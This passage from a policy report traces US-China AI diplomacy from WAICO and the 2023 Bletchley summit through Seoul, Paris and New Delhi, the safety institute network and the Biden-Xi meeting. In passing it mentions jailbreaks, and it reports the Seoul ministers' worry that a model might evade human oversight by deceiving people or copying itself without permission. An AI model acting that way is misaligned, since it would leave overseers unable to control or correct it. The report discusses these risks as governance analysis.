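Basu, a researcher on digital sovereignty, holds the opposite view. Two months before the signing, Basu expected China to use WAICO to agree with friendly governments on positions that favour state control over individual rights, then take those positions to the UN. Exported technology could have a similar effect, since a Chinese model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people used it. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues similarly in the CEIAS collection that WAICO can gradually make China's approach look normal by training officials and convening governments, without replacing existing bodies. Caster nonetheless calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

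Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China proposed, which was accurate in May 2026 but out of date by the end of July. The overlap with the Friends Group supports Basu's broader point that these countries want to deal with several powers at once. The opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (Washington Examiner, 2026) treats WAICO as a rival bid and presents a G20 ministers' statement as the start of Washington's response, although China's representatives joined that statement.

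The Initiative's own text supports the suspicion that China wants relief from chip controls. policycn's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's analysis, which contrasts an open path centred on WAICO with an American one based on export controls. WAICO cannot lift those controls, because the United States wrote them and is not a member. But it could bring governments together to object to them, and help Chinese companies find customers abroad for models that anyone can download. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China wants such open models to become the global default and undercut American companies. She adds that giving models away leaves Chinese developers with little profit.

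Both readings can be true, since a Tanzanian official who learns to run an AI system gains something even if Beijing also hopes for Tanzania's vote. Blablová's description best fits the present evidence. In it, WAICO mostly brings into one organization work that China was already doing with individual countries, and may give China a standing group of supporters at the UN.

The agreement's rules on voting and money would be the first place to look for better evidence. If other members can outvote China and choose the organisation's head, the offer is more likely to be sincere. A large Chinese share of the budget would matter less, since hosts often pay for the organisations they invite. Contracts would be stronger evidence. Members that receive training and computing power should be free to use them with American, European or their own models, and a pattern of aid tied to Chinese suppliers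 would support the sceptics.

Researchers could also test Basu's prediction about the UN by comparing how members voted on AI before and after they joined. Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because countries already close to Beijing were more likely to sign. The organisation's statements will offer another clue, particularly if they are mostly about export controls and contain little about safety.

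The most informative evidence would be a step that goes against China's interests. Blablová notes studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Members that build public services on Chinese models therefore have good reason to want them independently tested. If WAICO ran such tests and published the failures, it would help its members while doing some harm to companies in China, its host country. The three areas of work announced in July include no testing of this kind.

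## The Bletchley summit: one text endorsed by both

Two weeks after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese vice-minister and the US commerce secretary spoke from the same stage at the AI Safety Summit in England. The British government had invited both countries to the summit, which it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Representatives came from the European Union and 28 countries, including China, India, Brazil and the whole G7.

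### The dispute over the invitation

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. By August Britain was keen to invite China, and Japan was against it. *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Japan had told Britain it would not support an invitation. Japan thought it was too early to bring China into top-level talks because the G7 had not yet reached its own agreement, and one alternative under discussion was a summit of G7 leaders alone. *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also lists Japan among the opponents of inviting China.

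Japan was leading the Hiroshima process and had an interest in finishing it before the summit. Cui Hongjian, a Chinese scholar quoted by Global Times, gave a less generous explanation, that Japan wanted to be the only Asian country with a voice on the subject. The G7 published its Code two days before the summit opened, which was roughly the order Japan wanted.

The British government explained its decision in a written answer to Parliament on 17 October. It argued that it could not protect the public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading countries in the field. The dangers it mentioned were biological and cyber attacks.

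In Britain, the loudest objections came from Sunak's own Conservative Party. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that Truss, the previous prime minister, asked Sunak to cancel the invitation. She argued that Beijing used technology to oppress people, saw AI as a tool of state control, and would not abide by anything agreed at the summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. But the party's critics of China were divided. Bob Seely, an MP who wanted a tougher policy, broadly welcomed the invitation, though he warned that China might see what everyone was doing and then "do their own thing".

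In UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak replied on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted he was not completely certain that the Chinese would come. To address the worry about giving secrets away, the minister for AI, Jonathan Berry, promised in City AM's *UK minister* that the summit would discuss safety and not advances in the technology, which Britain would share only with its allies.

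Berry's distinction is a fair answer to Seely, although it can be hard to explain how a dangerous capability was found without revealing something about the model. Truss's prediction is harder to assess because the text China endorsed at Bletchley contained almost no commitments it could break. The prediction would have mattered more for an agreement to test each other's models, but the governments that made such an agreement at the summit did not include China.

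### Two delegations

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. The US secretary of commerce, Gina Raimondo, spoke at the opening session, and Vice President Kamala Harris represented the country on the second day, as the White House had announced in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023). Wu ranked well below Harris. The CAC, not Wu's ministry, ran China's pre-release checks on chatbots.

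Wu described AI as "uncertain, unexplainable" and lacking in transparency, according to PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. This was frank for an official whose government wanted to lead the industry. Wu added that China was ready to talk to all sides about AI safety and to help build an international AI governance framework. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) records a promise to develop AI for good with a "people-centred approach".

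Much of the rest of Wu's speech came from the Global AI Governance Initiative. According to Reuters, Wu told the summit that countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, and should share their knowledge of it. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* emphasized a larger role for developing countries.

Raimondo's speech also mixed cooperation with rivalry. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) argued that countries should look for global solutions "even as nations compete vigorously" and pointed out that the superpowers had managed to cooperate in the nuclear age. She also called on every country to keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands". She did not say whose, but her department had tightened export controls on AI chips for China two weeks earlier. Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center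 for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took Wu's line about equal rights as a reference to those controls, in an interview for Henshall (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. Drexel also noticed that Wu defended the open release of AI models, a practice that benefits China and that some in the West were reconsidering.

Raimondo used the speech to announce a US AI Safety Institute, a government body that would develop safety standards and test advanced models, and promised a formal partnership with the British institute that Sunak had announced the week before. The same day, Harris gave a separate speech on AI at the US embassy in London (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global deal a distant hope* reported that some at the summit thought the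 two American announcements had upstaged Sunak. Attendees also told the paper that the United States, the EU and China had each tried to assert their dominance. Vera Jourova, a vice-president of the European Commission, openly admitted she had come to "sell" the EU's AI Act.

### What the Declaration says about risk

On the first day, the countries agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, a text of a little over two pages. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) begins with the benefits of AI and familiar concerns such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. It then turns to the "frontier", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also includes narrow AI systems with capabilities that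 could cause harm, so a program that only designs proteins might qualify if it were dangerous enough.

This definition is broader than the one in Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, because it has no computing-power threshold. It is also less precise. Taken literally, "today" means November 2023, and many models now match the best ones of that month. Nobody has had to settle what "today" means, because nothing in the Declaration depends on whether a particular model is at the frontier.

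The Declaration names deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of substantial risk. The second means that an AI system may do something its makers did not want and could not prevent. The Declaration's explanation is that people do not fully understand these models' capabilities and so cannot easily predict them. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI making disinformation worse.

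The Declaration then makes its strongest claim, that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the models' most significant capabilities. It does not estimate how likely that harm is, but neither government needed to concede even this much. China's Initiative had insisted on human control without describing what might happen if people lost it. In the Declaration, Beijing accepted that the harm could be catastrophic even if nobody intended it.

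Under the Declaration, developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, including through testing. The governments also encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. These passages resemble the Hiroshima Code but are much less detailed. AI companies were not parties to the Declaration, and the governments did not promise to make them do any of this.

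The Declaration mentions human rights several times but never democracy, which the G7 had put in the preamble of its Code. It also omits the complaints about trade barriers and coercive measures that China had put in its Initiative. It does call for helping developing countries and bridging the digital divide, both Chinese themes that Western governments could easily accept. It is unclear which government asked for which omission, but the result is close to the two earlier texts without the parts that the other side could not endorse. The Declaration also leaves out military AI, which was not a main subject of discussion on either day, according to the UK government's summary of the summit.

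### What the Declaration leaves to each state

The declaration also lets every government opt out of almost everything in it. Countries may classify risks "where appropriate", according to their "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They will cooperate to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. The two-part agenda at the end is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and then develop "respective" policies, with countries collaborating as appropriate and recognising that their approaches may differ.

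This wording let China keep its filing system, the EU its planned AI Act and the United States its voluntary commitments. Expecting more from a two-day meeting of 28 countries with such different laws would have been unrealistic. But the wording also allowed a government to do nothing after 1 November and still comply with the Declaration.

In the Declaration's firmest wording, the countries "resolve" to sustain and widen their cooperation, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and keep a global dialogue going. They do not set a budget or a deadline, create an organisation, or agree to tell each other about dangerous models or accidents. The only future date is in the statement that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024". The Declaration is a shared statement, one step below the Hiroshima Code on the ladder of commitments.

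The published Declaration has no signatures, only a list headed "The countries represented were", though politicians and journalists often describe the countries as having signed it. New Zealand joined the commitment in October 2024. UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the press release from the summit's first day, accurately describes the Declaration as establishing a "shared understanding" of opportunities and risks. The release also promises a "new joint global effort" to make AI safe, but the Declaration provides few mechanisms for carrying it out.

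### The second day and the testing statement

The summit produced two further results on 2 November, and only one of them had everyone's support.

| Result | Who agreed | China's position | What the participants undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (1 November) | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed it | To cooperate on understanding the risks and develop their own policies |
| "State of the Science" report (2 November) | All the countries represented | Supported it | To support an independent scientific report |
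| Testing statement (2 November) | Ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies | Not on the list | To develop government-led testing of new models, with the companies' support |

According to the UK government's summary, "all countries in attendance" welcomed the science report, while "a number of countries" and the developers agreed to state-led testing.

The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments and companies involved. The governments were the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU and three close partners (Australia, Singapore and South Korea). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

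Under the statement, each government has a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in its country, before and after release. The tests should cover capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments planned to build their own expertise, exchange staff and work towards common methods. Where safe, they would share results with other countries where the model would be used. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

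Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. It is more concrete than the Declaration because it concerns a particular activity and the leading Western developers took part. But the governments only "plan" to do most of these things, "depending on their circumstances". The statement does not require companies to hand over models by any date or specify a test result that would stop a release.

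Sunak also claimed that until then only the developers had tested the safety of new models, but Chinese officials were already checking public chatbots before release, although mainly for political content. China's government had the most experience of making companies submit to such tests, yet it was not part of the agreement on testing. Its regulators could at least have described how a state gets access to a private company's model and what it does when the model's answers are unsatisfactory.

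### Did China stay out or did Britain leave it out?

A week before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that Britain planned to invite Chinese officials to the first day only and reserve the second for "like-minded" countries. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden suggested on television on 1 November that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. On 2 November Reuters reported that China was missing from the testing list and from that day's talks.

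The second half of that report was wrong, or at least incomplete. The next day China's science ministry announced that Wu had been present on the Thursday. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge*. Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray, of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also place Wu at the closed-door meetings of government leaders on the second day, in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (University of Southampton, 2023).

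Neither government has confirmed whether Britain offered China a place in the testing agreement or whether China refused one. The Chinese ministry would not explain why China had not agreed to the proposal, and referred questions about the meeting to the British. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. When asked why China had been left out of the final day, Sunak said only that he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process.

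It seems more likely that there was no offer. Britain had planned a like-minded session from the start, and the testing statement refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests". The list also leaves out 18 attending countries, including China, India, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland, which suggests that Britain picked a small group of allies and did not offer the text to every delegation. The group photograph is weaker evidence, since Reuters points out that Wu was junior to the other participants and that protocol may explain his omission.

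China might well have refused to join anyway. Joining would have meant accepting, at least in principle, that outsiders should examine Chinese models for national security risks and that Beijing should share some of the results with Washington. The American government would have had to accept the same terms for its own country's models, with results going to Beijing, so it was convenient for both governments that neither had to decide.

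The separation lasted beyond the summit. In 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that do this kind of testing. Claims Journal's *U.S. to Convene Global AI Safety Summit in November* (2024) lists its members as nine countries and the EU. The participants in the Bletchley testing had promised to "look to expand their cooperation with further countries", and the network included Kenya, which was not on the Bletchley testing list. It did not include China, the only non-member with developers close to the frontier.

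### The science report

The plan for a scientific report went ahead despite the divisions of the second day. Sunak modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, to lead the writing. According to the UK Government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" study of what frontier AI can do and what risks it brings. Sunak said every country had committed to nominate experts to a panel that would advise the writers.

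China could accept this report more easily than testing, because a review of published research does not require anyone to give foreigners access to a model. The report also gave Chinese scientists a place in a Western-led project when China was not part of the Hiroshima process.

Bengio's group delivered an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition, titled International AI Safety Report, in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated the advisory panel for the full edition. China's member was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the American member was Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official.

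Their agreement is narrower than their joint presence suggests. Independent experts wrote the report with full discretion over its content, and it does not recommend policies. The IPCC's member governments, by contrast, approve its main summaries line by line, which makes those summaries evidence of what governments accept. Bengio's report is mainly evidence of what scientists think. The 2025 edition groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It reports that experts disagree about loss of control, which some consider implausible and others likely. A little over a year earlier, the Declaration had named the danger in a single sentence that did not mention this disagreement.

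The second edition appeared in February 2026, backed by China and other countries but not by the United States. American scientists still took part, but Washington's decision ended joint support for the only product of Bletchley that both governments had continued to back after the summit. Most people in 2023 would have expected China to be the one to withhold support, since the worry in London then was whether the Chinese would attend.

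### Breakthrough or photo opportunity

Sunak said that China's attendance and agreement had proved two groups of critics wrong: those who opposed inviting it and those who thought an agreement with it impossible. He was right about the second group, at least to the extent that the United States and China endorsed the same text about catastrophic risks despite poor relations and a renewed clash over chips. Hall and Ray call it a "remarkable feat" to bring China, the EU and the United States together. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, also judged the summit a success in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, partly because Sunak had survived the row over China.

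Other supporters put less weight on the text. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that the relationships built before and during the summit mattered about as much as the commitments, since many of the ministers and company leaders were meeting for the first time. This is plausible but hard to test. Personal ties between officials are also fragile when governments change, and the British and American governments both changed within fifteen months.

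The critics mostly accept that the meeting was good diplomacy but doubt that it achieved anything else. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* finds "good optics, less substance" and dismisses the outcome as platitudes. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* calls both the Declaration and the testing agreement thin on detail. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* bases its criticism partly on the publicity around the event, including Sunak's live-streamed conversation with Elon Musk, and partly on the British government's habit of talking about leading the world while praising cooperation.

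Hall and Ray admired the Declaration, but they suspect that 28 governments could agree on it because the agenda favoured "nebulous long-term risks" over nearer and more divisive ones such as election disinformation and copyright. They add that the guest list outside government was crowded with American and European institutions, many of them funded by large technology companies. Non-governmental guests had at most a month's notice, and a British visa took three weeks on average.

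They are probably right that agreement was easy, because a government risks little by admitting that catastrophe is possible if the admission carries no duties. But their description fits loss of control better than it fits cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are the Declaration's main examples and already worried security officials in 2023. The governments did not avoid the nearer problems altogether, since the Declaration also mentions disinformation, bias and privacy, but it is just as vague about them.

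The disagreement in Henshall's article between Drexel and Robert Trager, who studies the international governance of AI at Oxford, matters more for relations between Washington and Beijing. Drexel thought it a mistake to conclude that the two countries were "coming together on AI". In his view, the United States had declared something close to economic war on China's AI industry, and American diplomats complained that Beijing put its wider contest with Washington ahead of work on shared problems. China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 supports the complaint.

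Trager answered that rivals can cooperate on a narrow interest without becoming friends, and cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while they were bitter opponents. The comparison is less encouraging in other respects. The treaty mainly restrained countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and inspectors could check what those countries did with their nuclear material. An agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the two leading countries themselves.

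Bletchley left this disagreement unresolved because it required no concessions from either country, but both endorsed the same description of the danger. This result was modest but arguably necessary, because governments that deny a risk have no reason to negotiate about it. Trager hoped that later summits would supplement direct talks between the two countries, and thought it good to have "multiple irons in the fire".

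## The summits after Bletchley: Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

After Bletchley, the series continued with summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Of the two countries, only the United States signed in Seoul and only China signed in Paris. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

| Document | Names on the official list | United States | China | How much concerns safety |
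|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders, 21 May 2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | One of three stated goals, with support for safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (22 May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Six of the 13 paragraphs between preamble and conclusion |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | One short paragraph and a few passing mentions |
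| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | Two paragraphs on "secure and trusted AI" |

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts kept the Bletchley guest list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

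The leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), came from the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. In it, they support the Hiroshima Code and promise to protect "democratic values". China was not asked to endorse the declaration, and could hardly have accepted that wording.

The ministers' meeting was a better test because Chinese officials took part. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is much more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned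 to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their own countries.

Accounts differ on whether China signed this statement. The Independent reported that it did not, while the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives had signed "ministerial and business statements". China is not on the official list in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The foundation may have meant the separate safety commitments that 16 companies, at least one of them Chinese, made at the summit.

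The British release says that China joined the day's discussions on safety but does not explain why China did not sign. The ministers' text mentions neither democracy nor the Hiroshima Code, so political wording is a weaker explanation here than for the leaders' text. The passage on outside evaluation is a more likely obstacle, since it resembles the Bletchley agreement on testing that did not include China. However, Brazil had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and did not sign in Seoul either, so the reason could also be slow approval at home.

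### Paris, February 2025

France held the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. It was far larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The final text was a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain. CSIS and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) both give a total of 61. The French presidency had said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, which could explain the difference.

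*Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) called China's signature a surprise because of the country's human rights record. The signature is less surprising in light of China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The Paris statement favours open AI models, help for developing countries and the UN's work on AI, all of which China had been promoting since 2023. It also acknowledges the Hiroshima process and calls for AI based on human rights, and Beijing accepted both. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who ranked well above the vice-minister it had sent to Bletchley. Speaking for Xi, Zhang said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI.

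Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States gave no immediate reason for refusing. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The closest thing to a public explanation was a speech by Vice President JD Vance, who told the leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and spoke instead about "AI opportunity". Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry and criticised European rules on online content and data. He also ruled out working with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance, which CSIS took as a hint at China.

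Britain had nearly the opposite complaint. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told reporters that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security. He denied that Britain was following the United States.

The British criticism was fair. The paragraph on safety praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments launched there, and promises further work on the risks AI poses to "information integrity". It does not mention weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by this date, although most of the governments behind that plan signed in Paris. An American signature would therefore have done very little for frontier safety.

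Some people who wanted a stronger text were glad to see governments refuse this one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, had urged them not to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The first subject he listed for the next summit was the need for democracies to keep the lead in AI, which was unlikely to make agreement with China easier.

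### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. On the last day, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration came out the following evening with American and Chinese endorsements, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported.

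The number of endorsements also varies between accounts. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Another official copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 89 and omits Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Fortune counted 88, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, 86 countries, so governments were probably still joining after the first announcement. The United States and China are on both official lists.

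Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* finds the American endorsement noteworthy, since the Trump administration had refused to sign in Paris and had withdrawn from several multilateral organisations. But the declaration hardly conflicts with what Kratsios said. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and refers to respect for national sovereignty, and governments mostly "take note" of projects that others may join if they like.

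Negotiators seem to have removed some of what Washington disliked. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that the "AI Safety Commons" in the original proposal became a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and best practices. The final text also omits "inclusivity", which was a central theme of Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address. DGA Group attributes such changes to "external pressure". American officials are the most likely source, since they had reportedly objected to references to inclusivity at the Paris summit, but other governments may also have objected.

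China endorsed the declaration but barely attended the summit. TIME called China "all but absent" and noted that it is India's strategic adversary. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) notes that the dates clashed with the Chinese New Year. The American and Chinese endorsements are therefore poor evidence that officials from the two countries worked anything out with each other. The two governments could still endorse a joint text on AI, but not one about its dangers, now that Washington no longer backed the science report begun at Bletchley.

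### From safety to "action" and "impact"

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios credited Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The change had already begun while Biden was president. In Seoul, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. By then France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit", and French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics.

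President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract money for French AI, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment around the time of the Paris summit. India wanted to see AI spread through the developing world and to showcase its own industry. TIME described the Paris and New Delhi summits as trade fairs as much as diplomatic meetings.

The new theme also suited both powers. Washington and Beijing can easily agree that more countries should use AI, because each hopes to supply it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents American technology as a way for allies to gain control over their own AI. China offers developing countries training, along with models that anyone can download.

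There is a reasonable case for the wider agenda. Most of the governments invited have no frontier developer to regulate, so a summit only about frontier risks would give them little to do. Specialists can also work on safety without a summit. In Paris they discussed loss of control at side events, and CSIS found that many of the companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had kept that promise.

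The change was, however, a loss for relations between the United States and China. Bletchley had put catastrophic risk on the official agenda of a meeting that both governments attended. Much of the technical work that governments do on such risks has since moved to a network of institutes that does not include China. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### The network of safety institutes

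Staff at a government AI safety institute typically get access to a model from the developer, sometimes before release. They test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they try to break its safeguards. The developer can then fix any problems they find, but most institutes have no power to stop a release.

The plan for a network came from the leaders' session in Seoul. The ten countries and the EU promised in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to cooperate on AI safety science on the basis of "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November. Its founders were institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the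 United Kingdom and the United States.

China did not take part in the leaders' session, so it was not among the governments that planned the network. This cannot fully explain its absence from the network, because Kenya became a founding member without having signed the statement of intent. China also had no single institute to send in November 2024, though this became less of an obstacle within three months.

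Around the time of the Paris summit, China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing universities, laboratories and research centres instead of creating a new government office. CSIS describes it as China's answer to calls for a safety institute, but notes that it works somewhat differently from the American and British ones. The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to. It is less clear that it could commit the government to anything or obtain an unreleased model from a company, as the CAC can when it checks a public chatbot.

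The network still had the same ten members in December 2025, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Mistrust is probably the main reason China remained outside, since a test that shows how well a model can attack computer networks can also show how to use it for such attacks.

Governments were also dropping the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institutes' international network dropped the word that December, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and lists Britain as its coordinator.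 MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) summarises the official explanation as a "re-focus" on methods for testing and evaluation.

The new name describes work the institutes had always meant to do. Members have since met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. A narrower technical focus could in theory make it easier to include China, since advice on running tests well is less sensitive than the results.

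For now the network gives American and Chinese testers no regular place to meet. They can examine each other's published models without contact. In 2025 the American center evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which anyone can download. Chinese testers cannot examine the leading American models this way, because their developers keep the weights private.

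## The Biden-Xi meeting during the 2023 APEC summit

The AI summits gave American and Chinese officials few chances for bilateral talks on AI risks. Biden and Xi promised such talks on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, when they met at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, about 40 kilometres south of San Francisco.

Both presidents were in California for the annual leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that deals mainly with trade. The other leaders took no part in the conversation at Filoli, and the promise on AI was not an APEC decision. The Golden Gate Declaration of 17 November (APEC, 2023) does not mention AI. The closest it comes is welcoming "a continued international discussion on governance for digital technology". APEC ministers, who met on 14 and 15 November, mentioned AI only in passing, including "discussions on artificial intelligence"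 among the year's work on the digital economy.

### Restoring contact

Blinken's trip to Beijing, postponed in February because of the balloon, took place in June 2023. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen followed in July and Raimondo in August. Officials summarized the rest of the preparation in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), held six days before the presidents met. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had met Wang Yi three times in eight months. China had sent its vice president, its foreign minister and a vice premier to the United States. The two governments had also begun working-level consultations on subjects such as arms control, maritime issues and debt, but the officials did not mention any on AI.

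The balloon had strengthened the American case for regular contact. One official on the call recalled that senior people in Beijing had been hard to reach during the episode.

On AI, Sullivan had already suggested that the nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. On the November call, however, officials kept expectations low. "We're not talking about a long list of outcomes or deliverables," one of them told reporters. A journalist asked whether fentanyl, AI and Americans detained in China would come up, and was told that all three were possible.

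### Two accounts of one promise

The presidents issued no joint statement on AI, so the evidence for what they promised comes mainly from two readouts, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023).

| Point | White House readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
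| The promise | The leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks | The presidents "agreed to promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation", including "government talks on AI" |
| Purpose of the talks | To address risks and "improve AI safety" | Not stated |
| Other mentions of AI | None | A field of common interest, in which both presidents favour cooperation |
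| Position among the results | After fentanyl and military contacts | Beside the working group on narcotics, before military contacts |
| Technology controls | The US will keep its advanced technology from undermining its own security | US controls and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" |
| Date, agenda, delegation | None | None |

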